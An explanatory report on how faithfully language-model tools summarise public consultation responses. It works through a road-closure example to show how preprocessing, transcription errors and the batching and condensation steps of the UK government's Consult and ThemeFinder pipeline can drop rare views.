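# Faithfulness of language model summaries of public consultation input

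## Public consultations and what makes a summary of one faithful

In a public consultation, a public body invites anyone to comment on a proposal, such as a ministry's changes to disability benefits or a council's plan to close a road. Under the UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018*, departments should consult while a policy is still taking shape and take the responses into account as they take it forward. In some cases the law also requires them to consider the responses.

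The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator, a government team that builds AI tools, estimates that analysing the responses takes hundreds of thousands of hours of civil servants' time a year. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can sort and summarise text on that scale in hours, and governments have begun to use them for this. Beth Simone Noveck, who teaches public servants how to run public engagement, sees a danger in this. She argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that every act of compression determines what an institution comes to know and what it loses sight of.

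Colson and Geeson (2017), in *Better consultations, better evidence*, reported on 22 interviews with civil servants, a contractor and people who respond to consultations. They found that most officials in charge of a policy work from a summary and do not read all the responses themselves. If the summary leaves out a point, the person who decides may never see it.

### What people send in

A typical consultation offers a questionnaire and also accepts emails and letters, as one by Transport Scotland did. Some questions are closed, so respondents tick a box and analysts can chart the answers directly. Others invite free text, which takes far more work to analyse because a single comment may be ambiguous or raise several issues.

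People who write letters often ignore the questions. In its guidance, the Scottish Government tells staff to read each letter through and decide which question each part best answers. Analysts have only a written record of what people said at a town hall meeting. If the meeting discussed the same questions, staff may sort that record under the same themes as the written responses, but they should mark it as coming from an event. Staff also read comments on the government's Facebook page and report them separately.

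Some responses come from campaigns, in which an organisation supplies a template and thousands of people send in the same words. When the European Commission consulted on sustainable corporate governance, it received 472,066 responses and treated only 855 as coming from outside a campaign, according to *Campaigns and Consultations* from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA). Practice varies on what to do with the copies. Some of the officials whom Colson and Geeson interviewed read the template once and count the copies, then use the count to decide how to handle publicity but not to shape the policy. A department can set copies aside and still include their message in the summary. After civil society groups complained, the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, agreed that the Commission should have summarised the responses from a citizens' campaign in its report, according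 to The Parliament Magazine's *Is the EU's consultation process broken?*

### How analysts have traditionally read the responses

Analysts make sense of free text by coding it. They list themes, each a short label for a point that appears in several responses, and then assign every response to the themes it expresses.

The Scottish Government advises staff to begin with about ten responses from a range of individuals and important organisations. The analyst notes the points that recur under each question, groups them into a list of themes and sub-themes, adds an "other" category for points that don't fit, and asks a specialist to review the list. The analyst then reads every response and codes each comment under every theme it touches. New points emerge during this reading, and whenever the list changes, the analyst has to recode the earlier responses to match.

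Contractors follow the same steps with more people. The Department for International Trade's *Consultation methodology* describes how the polling company Ipsos MORI handled four consultations on possible trade agreements in 2018. Its coders built a first list of codes for each open question from the first 50 responses. When a new issue appeared, they added a code worded to match the exact sentiment of the response, and they sent the updated list to the department each week. Supervisors checked at least 10% of the coded responses. During analysis, the team merged the detailed codes into fewer key themes.

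A starting sample of that size will usually miss a rare point. If 10 of 1,000 responses make the point, a random sample of 10 will include none of them about 90% of the time, and a random sample of 50 will miss them all about 60% of the time. The point can still be caught later, when a person reads every response and can add a theme. It can also be lost at the end, when the team merges narrow codes into broad ones.

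Consultation analysts also differ on whether to count responses. The Incubator for AI describes a conventional process that ends with a summary of how often each theme appeared. The Scottish Government tells its staff to count only the answers to closed questions, because open questions are meant to bring out a range of views. Its reports still need words for quantity, and its *Long term conditions framework* analysis defines "some" as 11% to 25% of respondents, "many" as 26% to 50%, and "the majority" as 51% to 74%.

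The human process is not a perfect benchmark either. In *Consult Evaluation*, an earlier report from the Incubator, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) mention an unpublished test in which two reviewers disagreed on the exact set of themes 40% of the time. They also note that teams often draw up the list of themes from only a sample of responses because the task is so demanding.

### Why a count is not a vote

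People choose whether to answer a consultation, so those who do are not a random sample of the population. The Scottish Government therefore warns staff against writing "most of the women" when they mean the majority of the women who replied. The Consultation Institute, a British body for good consultation practice, adds that consultations tend to over-represent people who already have a voice. An organisation that advertises 10,000 responses has shown only that 10,000 people were able to respond, not that it heard from a fair cross-section of the population.

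Officials also give weight to what a response contains. The civil servants in Colson and Geeson's interviews wanted to know why people held a view, and one response with new evidence could influence them more than a hundred objections without any. Similarly, the US environmental regulator, the EPA, advises the public that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has tips for commenters on its website, which include that the process is not a vote.

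Colson and Geeson found that many respondents instead approach a consultation as a democratic exercise, closer to a petition than to a call for evidence. A summary has to serve both purposes, but they place different demands on it. Gathering evidence requires including every distinct argument, however few people made it, while giving people a say also requires showing how the respondents divided.

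### An example: closing a road

Suppose a council proposes to close a street to through traffic and receives 1,000 responses. To keep the arithmetic simple, each response makes one main point. Of the respondents, 700 are in favour and 250 against. Another 40 take no side and ask for disabled parking near the closure. The last 10 say that the closure would cut an ambulance route. Someone, or some program, then writes a summary in six sentences:

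> Seven in ten respondents supported the closure. Many expected safer walking and cycling. Others looked forward to less noise and cleaner air. Parents welcomed a safer way to school. A quarter of respondents opposed the closure. They feared longer car journeys and a loss of trade for local shops.

If the responses do contain all those reasons, the summary is accurate. It also reads well, and its split between the two sides is about right, but a councillor who relied on it would not learn about the ambulances.

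Support, coverage and proportionality are separate properties of a summary. Support means that the responses back each statement in the summary. Coverage means that a given response's point appears in the summary. Proportionality means that the space or weight a view gets matches the share of responses that express it. If *k* of *n* responses express a view and the summary has *L* sentences, the view's strict share is *L* × *k*/*n* sentences. For the ambulance route, that is 6 × 10/1,000, or 0.06 of a sentence.

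| View | Responses | Strict share of six sentences | Whole sentences | Summary length at which the view earns a full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 700 | 4.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Against | 250 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled parking | 40 | 0.24 | 0 | 25 |
| Ambulance route | 10 | 0.06 | 0 | 100 |

The six sentences are therefore fully supported and as proportional as whole sentences allow. The omission follows from the rule and not from any error in writing them. Under strict proportionality, the summary would need 100 sentences before one of them covered the ten respondents.

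The coverage figure depends on whether one counts responses or distinct points. The summary includes the main point of 950 of the 1,000 responses (95%), but two of the four distinct points (50%). Reporting only the first figure would make the summary look nearly complete. Researchers also treat coverage as a matter of degree. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), an experiment with American participants, calls it "representativeness" and has each person rate from 1 to 5 how well a summary captures their own opinion.

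A different six-sentence summary could fail in other ways. If it gave three sentences to the ambulance route and one to each of the other views, it would have full support and full coverage, but a reader would think that emergency access had dominated the consultation. If it kept the original proportions of four sentences to two but claimed that supporters had cited a fall in accidents on nearby streets, which none of them mentioned, it would lack full support.

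Support depends only on what people wrote, even if they were wrong. The ambulance service might reply that its crews never use the street. The Scottish Government tells analysts to report such mistakes anyway and to explain the facts alongside them. Its example is a consultation on vetting people who work with vulnerable groups. Many respondents wrongly believed that voluntary organisations would have to obtain a range of information, when the proposal required them only to pass on what they already held. The policy team at first wanted to leave those comments out, but the analysts argued that the confusion was itself a finding, and the comments stayed in.

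Researchers have more than one standard for allocating space fairly. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, distinguishes ratio fairness, where the output matches the mix of the input, from equal fairness, where each side gets balanced coverage. If half the source articles lean left, a quarter sit in the centre and a quarter lean right, a summary that divides 80/15/5 fails ratio fairness. With four views and six sentences, equal fairness would give each view a sentence and a half, so the ambulance route, raised by ten people out of 1,000, would fill a quarter of the summary. That overcorrects, at least if the reader takes length as a sign of how many people held a view.

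Much of the conflict eases once the summary states the numbers. "Ten respondents said that the closure would cut an ambulance route" takes up a sixth of the space and still shows the reader exactly how few people made the point. Vague words show this less clearly. On the Scottish scale, the 250 opponents are "some" respondents, and the 40 and the 10 both fall into the lowest band. Thresholds are even worse for small groups. When the Incubator for AI compared rankings of themes, it left out themes expressed in under 5% of responses, partly because infrequent themes would affect the overall interpretation less. That is sensible for a ranking, where small changes in a rare theme's count can move it several places. But in the road closure example, the same threshold would remove both the disabled parking and the ambulance route, and the ambulance route might be the most consequential issue raised.

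Whether it is depends on who is reading. Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman, computer scientists at Harvard, write in ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025) that summarising always loses information and that deciding what is salient takes a judgement about purpose. A press officer may need only the 700 and the 250, but the engineer who has to place the bollards needs the ten. Doshi-Velez and Glassman add that a reader can easily disregard an irrelevant sentence, whereas a missing one causes larger problems. Coverage also takes more work to check than support, because the reviewer has to start from 1,000 responses rather than look for the backing for six sentences.

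### Stance and strength of feeling

Fidelity of stance means that a summary reports the position people took. A summary can mention a point and still get this wrong. "Respondents also commented on emergency access" mentions the right subject but omits the warning that the closure would cut the route. "Respondents welcomed the closure, with some reservations" is worse, because it presents 250 opponents as hesitant supporters.

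Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, treat this as a typical failure of language models, in which the summary averages out disagreement and suggests a consensus that does not exist. They attribute the failure to how a system combines opinions, since its input contains all the conflicting texts. They studied film reviews, in which about 40% of films received directly opposed verdicts on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. A verdict of "mixed" is less adequate for a road closure, because the street will either carry through traffic or not, and the council needs to know who wants which.

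A summary can also lose a stance that is neither support nor opposition. The 40 requests for disabled parking ask for something that might make the scheme acceptable, and The Consultation Institute warns that such suggestions drop out of the decision report unless analysts code them as a separate category. It also complains that a decision-maker can't learn from a total such as "63% oppose" why people oppose or what would change their minds.

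It is harder to say how a summary should treat strength of feeling, because officials disagree about its value. If a respondent writes that the closure could kill her father, a summary that says she "raised a concern" loses the intensity of her comment. Colson and Geeson found that communications staff want to know who feels strongly so that they can prepare for the reaction. Policy officials also want to understand the strength of public feeling, but they need objective evidence before they change a policy, and economists regard strong views as a possible sign of bias. These readers can decide for themselves how much weight to give strong feeling only if the summary reports it.

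### Four meanings of "minority"

A common worry about AI summaries is that they lose "minority views", a phrase that can mean at least four things. It can mean rare views, which few responses express, regardless of who holds them. It can mean dissenting views, which oppose the proposal or reject the question, and which may be common. It can mean the views of a minority group, whose members share a characteristic such as disability or language, whatever those views are. It can also mean the views of people who feel they are in a minority, whether or not they are.

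In the road example, the 250 opponents dissent, but they are not rare. The ambulance point is rare, but the people who raise it need not be dissenters, since some might accept a closure with a gap for emergency vehicles. The request for disabled parking is also rare. It concerns a minority group, but a respondent without a disability could have made it for a neighbour, and many disabled respondents may be among the 700 who simply want the road closed. The person who feels outnumbered could be a supporter of the closure whose whole street seems to oppose it.

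*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gives examples of the last kind. One participant, asked about tariffs, was unsure of their effect and wanted more data. Many others wrote something similar, but this participant believed that their opinion differed from most people's. Another made the very unusual argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but did not see themselves as being in a minority. The study's two definitions of a minority identified largely different people.

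What a fairness test can detect depends on how it defines fairness. Aghaebe and colleagues observe that early research on fair summaries examined whether they reflected social and demographic groups, and that work on the coverage of opinions came later. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) defines Equal Coverage, a measure of fairness between social groups. For each group, it takes the average chance that the summary covers a document from that group and subtracts the average for all documents. It then averages the absolute differences. A score of zero means that documents from every group are, on average, equally likely to be covered.

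Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 respondents are disabled, of whom 70 favour the closure and 30 ask for parking. The six-sentence summary covers 70% of them and 97.8% of the other respondents (880 of 900). These figures differ from the overall 95% by 25 and 2.8 points, so the Equal Coverage score is 13.9 points, which reflects a real problem. Adding a seventh sentence about disabled parking raises coverage to 100% for disabled respondents and 98.9% for everyone else. The score falls to about half a point, which is close to perfect, even though the summary still omits the ambulance route.

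## What is removed or altered before the model reads the responses

Before a language model summarises consultation responses, staff or software remove fakes and duplicates, drop answers that look too short or off topic, translate or exclude responses in other languages, and transcribe speech. A reviewer who later compares the summary with the remaining responses will not notice what these steps removed.

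Some responses are lost because software cannot retrieve or read them. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations, but only about 71% yielded usable text. Some records were unreachable, and the software could not read some of the PDFs. The usable share ranged from 43% at NIST, the US standards agency, to more than 95% at several other agencies. Evidence submitted as an attachment is more likely to be lost this way than text typed into a form.

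### Fake responses

In October 2023 the British government consulted on raising the age of sale for tobacco and on restricting vapes, including disposable ones. It received 118,756 responses and rejected 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots, which left 27,921 to analyse. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), officials rejected a response when its data did not fit the path a person would follow through the form. Many of the rejected responses were also duplicates, sent in quick succession from a small number of IP addresses.

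Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) says that no earlier peer-reviewed study had documented bots interfering with an official health consultation on such a scale. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the rejected responses answered only three questions, and that over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. It adds that if the health department had counted every response as genuine, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, whereas 79.6% of the valid responses supported them.

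None of the rejected responses contained free text. Counting them could have reversed the headline figure, but it would not have changed a summary of the written comments.

Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's work. The department refused their request for all the responses, citing cost, then withheld the metadata under exemptions for national security and law enforcement, and finally released a summary table and a file of answers. The rejected responses are so uniform that few of them probably came from real people, but outsiders cannot fully verify this. A department spokesperson told the Guardian that the controls had worked effectively. Bot Mutiny reports that Maani worries later campaigns could go undetected.

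Ireland's health department applied almost no filter to the 15,821 responses it received to a consultation on nicotine products, which ran from November 2023 to January 2024. It wanted to hear only from residents of Ireland, but a US lobbying group with links to the tobacco industry publicised the consultation abroad. The department accepted that respondents were residents if they ticked a box saying so. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, government told* (2024) quotes the department's explanation that it had collected no identifying information and so could not identify any response as fraudulent.

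A strict filter makes the opposite mistake and removes genuine responses. Suppose the ten people who raised the ambulance route in the road example live in the same sheltered housing block, discuss the closure over lunch and then respond from one shared computer. Their responses are nearly identical, arrive within an hour and come from a single IP address. A filter that relied on those signs would delete every response that raised the ambulance route. The British department's test of the path through the form would keep them, because it does not depend on what people wrote or whether they agreed with their neighbours.

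Filters that look for similar wording are also becoming less effective. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* describes how ChatGPT responded to a simple request with what resembled a mass campaign letter opposing a US Labor Department proposal, then turned it into a letter of support when asked. Someone faking a movement can evade a similarity filter by requesting thousands of different letters, but the filter will still catch a charity that openly sends one letter thousands of times. Officials may suspect that comments are fake but be unable to prove it. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that an air quality agency in Southern California received 20,000 comments against a rule to encourage heat pumps, and that their number and nature led it to doubt they were authentic. Stricter identity checks would help, but Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos points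 out that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

Officials can also label a response instead of deleting it. The vaping consultation required respondents to disclose links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. The government summarised their views separately under each question but said it gave them no weight in its decision, because a treaty obliges it to protect health policy from the industry. Readers could see that 64% of this group supported restrictions on disposable vapes, which few would have guessed if officials had deleted the responses.

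### Duplicates and campaign letters

Software usually finds campaign letters by measuring how much text they share. Spangher and colleagues used MinHash, which quickly estimates how much documents overlap by comparing the short word sequences they contain. They grouped near-identical comments into clusters and had a language model extract arguments only from representative comments in each cluster. This saves a great deal of computing, and loses nothing if the comments the model skips are true copies of the ones it reads.

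Many people add something of their own to a campaign letter. Suppose a respondent signs a 200-word letter and adds 20 words at the end about the ambulance that came for her husband. The original contains 196 overlapping five-word sequences. Her version contains 216, including all 196 from the original, so the overlap is 91%. A filter that merges letters above 90% would treat hers as a duplicate and drop her added words, unless it happened to pick her letter to represent the cluster. The people at risk of losing their additions are those who need a template to take part but have their own experience to add.

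Merging can be safer if the software first removes the template text and keeps the rest. This still leaves open how to count signatories, for example when the council's 1,000 responses arrive alongside a motoring group's letter against the closure, signed by 2,000 people.

| Counting rule | In favour | Against | Ambulance route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counts once | 700 of 1,001 (70%) | 251 of 1,001 (25%) | 10 of 1,001 (1.0%) |
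| Each signatory counts | 700 of 3,000 (23%) | 2,250 of 3,000 (75%) | 10 of 3,000 (0.3%) |
| Letter reported separately | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%), plus a letter with 2,000 signatories | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |

The same responses can show a large majority for the closure or a large majority against it, depending on whether the letter with 2,000 signatures is counted once or once per signatory. If it is counted once and makes an argument that nobody else makes, that argument has a count of one, and any threshold for rare themes will remove it. Counting every signatory instead cuts the share of responses that mention the ambulance route to a third, although the same ten people raised it.

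Real consultations can be even more lopsided. When Britain consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, all but 2,444 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. Counting clusters instead of individual comments also changes how responsive a government looks. Spangher and colleagues could link about 18% of individual US comments to an agency reply, but 27% to 87% of clusters, depending on the agency.

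US agencies seem to respond to the number of people who raise a concern, though officials who regard a consultation as a search for evidence may see no reason to record how many people signed. In *Chapter 5 Conclusion* of his study of American rulemaking, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord found that agencies were more likely to address concerns about distributive justice when more people raised them. If a tool reduces those people's submissions to one letter before anyone sees the total, it removes information that has influenced agencies in the past.

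However, a signature does not show who organised the campaign. Davey (2023) reports in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that 26% of submissions from individual vapers to an Australian consultation on vaping contained text from a template supplied by the tobacco and vaping industry. Those vapers may still have agreed with all of it. Reporting the letter separately, with its sponsor and the number of signatories, lets the reader weigh both. It is also the only one of the three rules that lets the reader work out the other two counts.

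### Short, off-topic and non-English answers

In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) studied how language models summarise comments on US environmental rules. They kept only comments in English of at least 50 words. The minimum length is reasonable for an experiment, which needs texts long enough to compare, but in a live consultation it would delete "Closing this road cuts the ambulance route to the hospital", which makes a complete point in ten words.

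Filtering for relevance is riskier because people often use one question to answer another. In the vaping consultation, the government asked whether shops would need new warning notices once the age of sale changed. The question took the change for granted, but some respondents used the comment box to oppose it, and officials reported this opposition as a theme. A program that kept only remarks about warning notices would have removed it.

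Excluding responses in a particular language directly removes a minority group, whatever its members think. Even research on fairness has done this. An academic audit of Canada's consultation on AI left out the responses in French. Translation keeps these people in, but it can change a negation or a local term, and a reviewer who reads only English can't catch the error. Keeping the original beside the translation allows someone who reads both languages to check it.

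Staff may also remove names and personal details to protect privacy, which can make the summary fairer. Kim and colleagues gave eight models the same 182 comments under different names and occupations. When the writer was a "street vendor" instead of a "financial analyst", the summaries preserved less of the original meaning and used simpler language. The effects of race were inconsistent, and gender had no effect. Deleting the occupation would remove that cue, but it would sometimes also remove evidence. "I drive an ambulance and use this street every night" loses most of its force without the first four words. The researchers also found automated redaction so unreliable that they reviewed every comment by hand.

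### Turning speech into text

At a town hall, people's words usually pass through speech recognition software before a language model reads them. Developers measure the software's mistakes with the word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

The error rate depends heavily on the speaker's accent. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English, comparing a standard accent in each dataset with the accent that fared worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between standard southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. These gaps are worst cases by design, but their persistence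 makes it less likely that newer systems will solve the problem on their own.

Speech recognition can make even more errors with dialects. *TRIDENT* (2025) cites tests in which the model Whisper had an error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois. The rate fell to 30% after researchers trained a smaller version on recordings of Patois, so a council that knows which dialects its residents speak can reduce these errors.

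Examining transcription errors one by one shows whether they matter, which an average error rate does not. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) did this in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, using five minutes of relaxed conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, recorded in a quiet room with individual microphones. Even in these good conditions, errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. The most common error was a wrong word in place of the right one, and most of these substitutions changed the meaning. The researchers could not make out the speech in 69 places. The transcription system wrote something in 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

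Suppose a resident tells a council meeting, "The ambulance can't get through if you close it." The software transcribes "can't" as "can". That is one wrong word in nine, an error rate of 11%. The language model then writes that one resident expected ambulances to get through after the closure. A reviewer who compares this summary with the transcript will find it fully supported, and a coverage check will find that it mentions emergency access. Only the recording shows that the resident was warning that ambulances would be blocked.

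Harrington and colleagues note that when a tool produces summaries automatically, the human reviewer may check only the summary, without going back to the transcript. They give the example of Justice Transcribe, which the British probation service uses for its meetings. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that summarises comments at American council meetings and links each summary to the video of the speaker. Linking to the video is a better safeguard, but it is imperfect because people who have already read a transcript tend to hear its wording in the recording.

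Short answers are especially likely to be transcribed wrongly. In *CARB* (2026), a test of speech recognition across accents, systems got between 34% and 68% of words wrong when the answer was a single word. Telling the systems what the conversation was about reduced errors overall, but also made them more likely to replace an unexpected answer with the expected one. The test used answers that were wrong in context, not political opinions. If the same thing happens with recordings of public meetings, it would most affect people whose comments are unexpected.

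Transcription software can also invent text when clips are very short. *PUBLICSPEAK* (2025), a paper on a system for transcribing local government meetings, reports that this happened often in segments of about one second and that joining them into segments of about 30 seconds reduced it. Software must also work out who is speaking, and if it merges two speakers, their two objections can look like one. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports speaker identification error rates of 17% to 22% in noisy committee sessions in Brockton, Massachusetts, against at most 6.8% in the other cities' council meetings.

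Officials who read a faulty transcript themselves may still rate the speaker lower. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) had 207 people watch talks with either accurate or faulty subtitles. The faulty subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content. Ratings fell by a similar amount for every accent, but this will happen more often to speakers whose accents the software transcribes badly.

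### Comments written with a model's help

A language model may also have changed a response before the person sent it. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model's help and some without. At every level of education, those with help found the writing easier and received higher ratings from reviewers, but they did not report understanding the policy any better.

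Writing assistance could help someone with little schooling write a comment that officials take seriously. It does not close the gap between groups, because more educated people gained as well, and a person who writes unaided now competes with more polished texts. Good prose has also become weaker evidence that the writer understands the proposal. Arsenault and Kreps found that education remained the strongest predictor of that understanding.

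Using a model to help write a comment can also affect whether it passes a filter applied before summarization. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), participants' drafts averaged 49 words and a model's rewrites averaged 73, so a 50-word minimum would have excluded a draft of average length but not its rewrite. The assisted comments were no more alike than those people wrote alone, so a duplicate filter would probably not have flagged them in particular.

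The risk is greater when the model supplies the argument as well as the wording. Spangher and colleagues asked models to comment on proposed US rules and found that only 18% to 30% of the feedback matched points that real commenters had made. The models wrote in general terms and rarely offered the citations or personal experience that people included. Most models also agreed more with the government's perspective than with any other group's, and least with that of labour unions. The researchers tested models working alone, whereas a person with a firm view can steer one. But a respondent who asks for a comment and sends it unedited may end up supporting the agency's position and leaving out information that only they had.

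## How a tool turns thousands of responses into a list of themes

Consult, a web application from the Incubator for AI, lists the themes in consultation responses and counts how many responses fall under each. It uses the Incubator's open-source package, ThemeFinder. A language model drafts a list of themes for each question, policy staff edit the list, and the model then assigns every response to the themes on it. Points missing from the edited list are not counted separately.

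In September 2026, the Incubator for AI was testing Consult on a few live consultations and planned to roll it out more widely in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

### The steps in the official record

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Consult*, the tool's transparency record, in May 2025. The record describes six steps and calls themes "topics". The default run no longer includes two of those steps, according to the Incubator for AI's *API reference*, which documents ThemeFinder's code as of March 2026.

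| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Default run, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question expansion | The question and a summary of the consultation's aims | A longer question with context | Absent |
| Sentiment labelling | Each response | A label for agreement or disagreement | Absent |
| Generation | Batches of responses | A list of themes for each batch | 50 responses per batch |
| Condensation | The themes from all batches | One much shorter list | Up to 75 themes at a time |
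| Refinement | The shorter list | A final list in neutral wording | Present |
| Mapping | Each response and the final list | The themes each response raises, if any | 20 responses per batch |

The 2025 record lists GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The Incubator's public documents don't make clear which model Consult runs now. The June 2026 setup instructions in the Incubator for AI's *ThemeFinder* still use GPT-4o in their example, but one setting has "4_1" in its name, which suggests GPT-4.1. The same page lists sentiment labelling as the first stage, but the default code skips it. The page also advises against using the package for critical work yet. Consult may not use the package's default settings.

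### Question expansion and sentiment labels

A question such as "Do you have any comments on the closure?" means little on its own, so question expansion adds background to help the model interpret the answers. DSIT warns that without this background, a model may misread acronyms and legal terms. But the background typically comes from the department's account of its aims. If the expanded question explains that the council wants safer walking and cleaner air, the model may treat comments on those subjects as more relevant than a response arguing that the council should have improved the buses instead. This risk is plausible but has not been measured.

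Sentiment labelling then sorts the responses by whether they agree or disagree with the proposal. Some responses fit neither label. "I'd support this if ambulances could still get through" is a conditional yes, and the 40 requests for disabled parking take no side. A mislabelled response stays in the data, but the model reads it alongside different responses, because the pipeline in the 2025 record uses the labels to form batches.

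### What batching can lose

In the generation step, the model reads one batch and lists the common themes in it. The code sets no minimum number of mentions, so whether a point counts as common depends on the prompt and the model.

An invented rule, which is not Consult's, shows what batching could lose. Suppose a program splits the road consultation's 1,000 responses at random into 20 batches of 50, and the model names a theme only if at least two responses in the same batch raise it. The program then misses a view whenever everyone who holds it lands in a different batch. For *k* people, the chance of this is

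(950/999) × (900/998) × (850/997) × …

with one factor for each person after the first. For the ten people who raised the ambulance route, it comes to about 7%. If only five people had raised it, the chance would be about 59%.

| People who hold the view | Chance of a miss if two in a batch are needed | Chance of a miss if three in a batch are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 59% | 98% |
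| 10 | 7% | 79% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 13% |

Changing the rule to require one more mention raises the chance of missing the ten people from 7% to 79%. A model that names every point it reads would miss none of them, but it would give the next step a far longer list to shorten.

The order of the responses also affects which ones are batched together. By default, ThemeFinder takes them in the order of the file. If the file follows the order of arrival, ten neighbours who respond on the same afternoon will probably share a batch, unlike ten strangers who each notice the problem in a different week.

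Batching responses by stance, as in the 2025 record, would make dissenters' objections less likely to be missed. Suppose 260 of the 1,000 respondents oppose the closure and five of them share an objection. Under the two-mention rule, a program that mixes all respondents across its batches misses the objection 59% of the time. If it puts the opponents into five separate batches of 52, it misses the objection 4% of the time. The default run of March 2026 no longer batches by stance, although a team that runs the steps separately can still group responses by any column in its data. *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models*, from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), reports that Lambeth council in London has built a similar tool that can analyse each age group separately.

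Another remedy is to shuffle the responses and run the step again. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a separate government tool that does this. Several model "analysts" each process all the responses in a different random order, and the tool pools their themes. Under the two-mention rule, three independent shuffles would cut the chance of missing a view shared by five people from 59% to 20%, and five shuffles would cut it to 7%. Repeated shuffling takes more computing and produces many more duplicate themes to merge.

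### Why condensation removes more

If each of the 20 batches yields ten themes, the model starts condensation with 200. "Safer walking" may appear 20 times in slightly different words, while the ambulance route may appear once. The model has to merge the duplicates using only the themes and the question, so it can't check the responses to see whether two similar labels stand for the same argument.

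ThemeFinder condenses up to 75 themes at a time, shuffles the results and repeats the process while more than 30 themes remain. It stops early if two passes in a row fail to shorten the list. Then it runs one more pass, however short the list already is. The documentation states that there is "no artificial target" for the number of themes, but the threshold of 30 works much like a target.

The threshold also stays the same however many people respond. A consultation with 100,000 responses would fill 2,000 batches, and at ten themes each the model would have to reduce 20,000 themes to about 30. A view held by 1% of respondents, or 1,000 people, could still lose its own theme.

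Losses build up over repeated passes. Suppose, again as an invented figure, that each pass has a one in five chance of merging the ambulance route into something broader. A list of 200 themes needs at least two passes, so the theme's chance of surviving is at most 64%, and it falls to 51% after three passes. If the theme also had only a 93% chance of emerging from the batches, its chance of surviving both steps is 60% with two passes and 48% with three. In this example, condensation is more likely than batching to lose the theme.

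Merging keeps the ten people in the total but counts them under a theme such as "traffic and access", along with 90 drivers who expect longer journeys. The dashboard then shows 100 responses about access, which is true but of little use to the engineer who has to place the bollards.

Consult has merged themes about minority groups in this way. In a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures, it produced one theme for all "protected characteristics", the legal term for traits such as age, disability and race. The Incubator for AI reported that staff split it into a theme for each characteristic. In its later evaluation for the Department for Work and Pensions, the Incubator for AI accepted that theme generation is necessarily "a condensation exercise", since nobody could follow an analysis with thousands of themes.

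Two optional functions in ThemeFinder shorten the results further. One groups themes into a hierarchy, with a target of ten, and by default returns only those that pass a "significance" threshold of 10%. The other identifies concerns that recur across several questions and discards any group with fewer than five themes. For example, if comments about the ambulance route produced one theme under each of three questions, they would not count as a recurring concern.

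### Neutral wording and mapping

During refinement, the model rewrites any theme that contains a judgement so that its wording is neutral. DSIT's examples of finished themes, from an imagined consultation on advertising unhealthy food, include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Neutral wording lets supporters and opponents share a theme, which keeps the list short, and it avoids presenting an argument as a fact.

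A neutral theme can also hide the objection. For example, "The closure would cut an ambulance route" becomes "emergency vehicle access". A respondent who expects ambulances to move faster on a quieter street belongs under the same theme, so a count of 15 could mean ten warnings and five endorsements. Officials can separate them if they also have each respondent's stance from a sentiment label or a tick-box question, but the default run no longer produces the sentiment label. In the Scottish trial, some reviewers chose "Other" because they needed somewhere to put negative responses, which suggests that neutral themes gave them no way to record opposition.

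In the mapping step, the model compares each response with the final list and assigns as many themes as apply, or none. If the model applies the themes strictly and assigns none to a response whose point is missing from the list, staff can find that response by searching for those without a theme. If it applies them loosely and picks the nearest one, the response looks fully processed and staff have no reason to open it.

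A response can also disappear because the model fails to process it. ThemeFinder's default run returns a list of the responses it could not map. It also lists the responses it could not process while generating themes, but discards that list, so staff can't tell from the results whether some responses contributed nothing to the themes.

### Clustering as an alternative

Older tools find themes by clustering. They turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then group responses whose embeddings are close together. BERTopic, a popular package of this kind, labels each group with words that distinguish it from the others.

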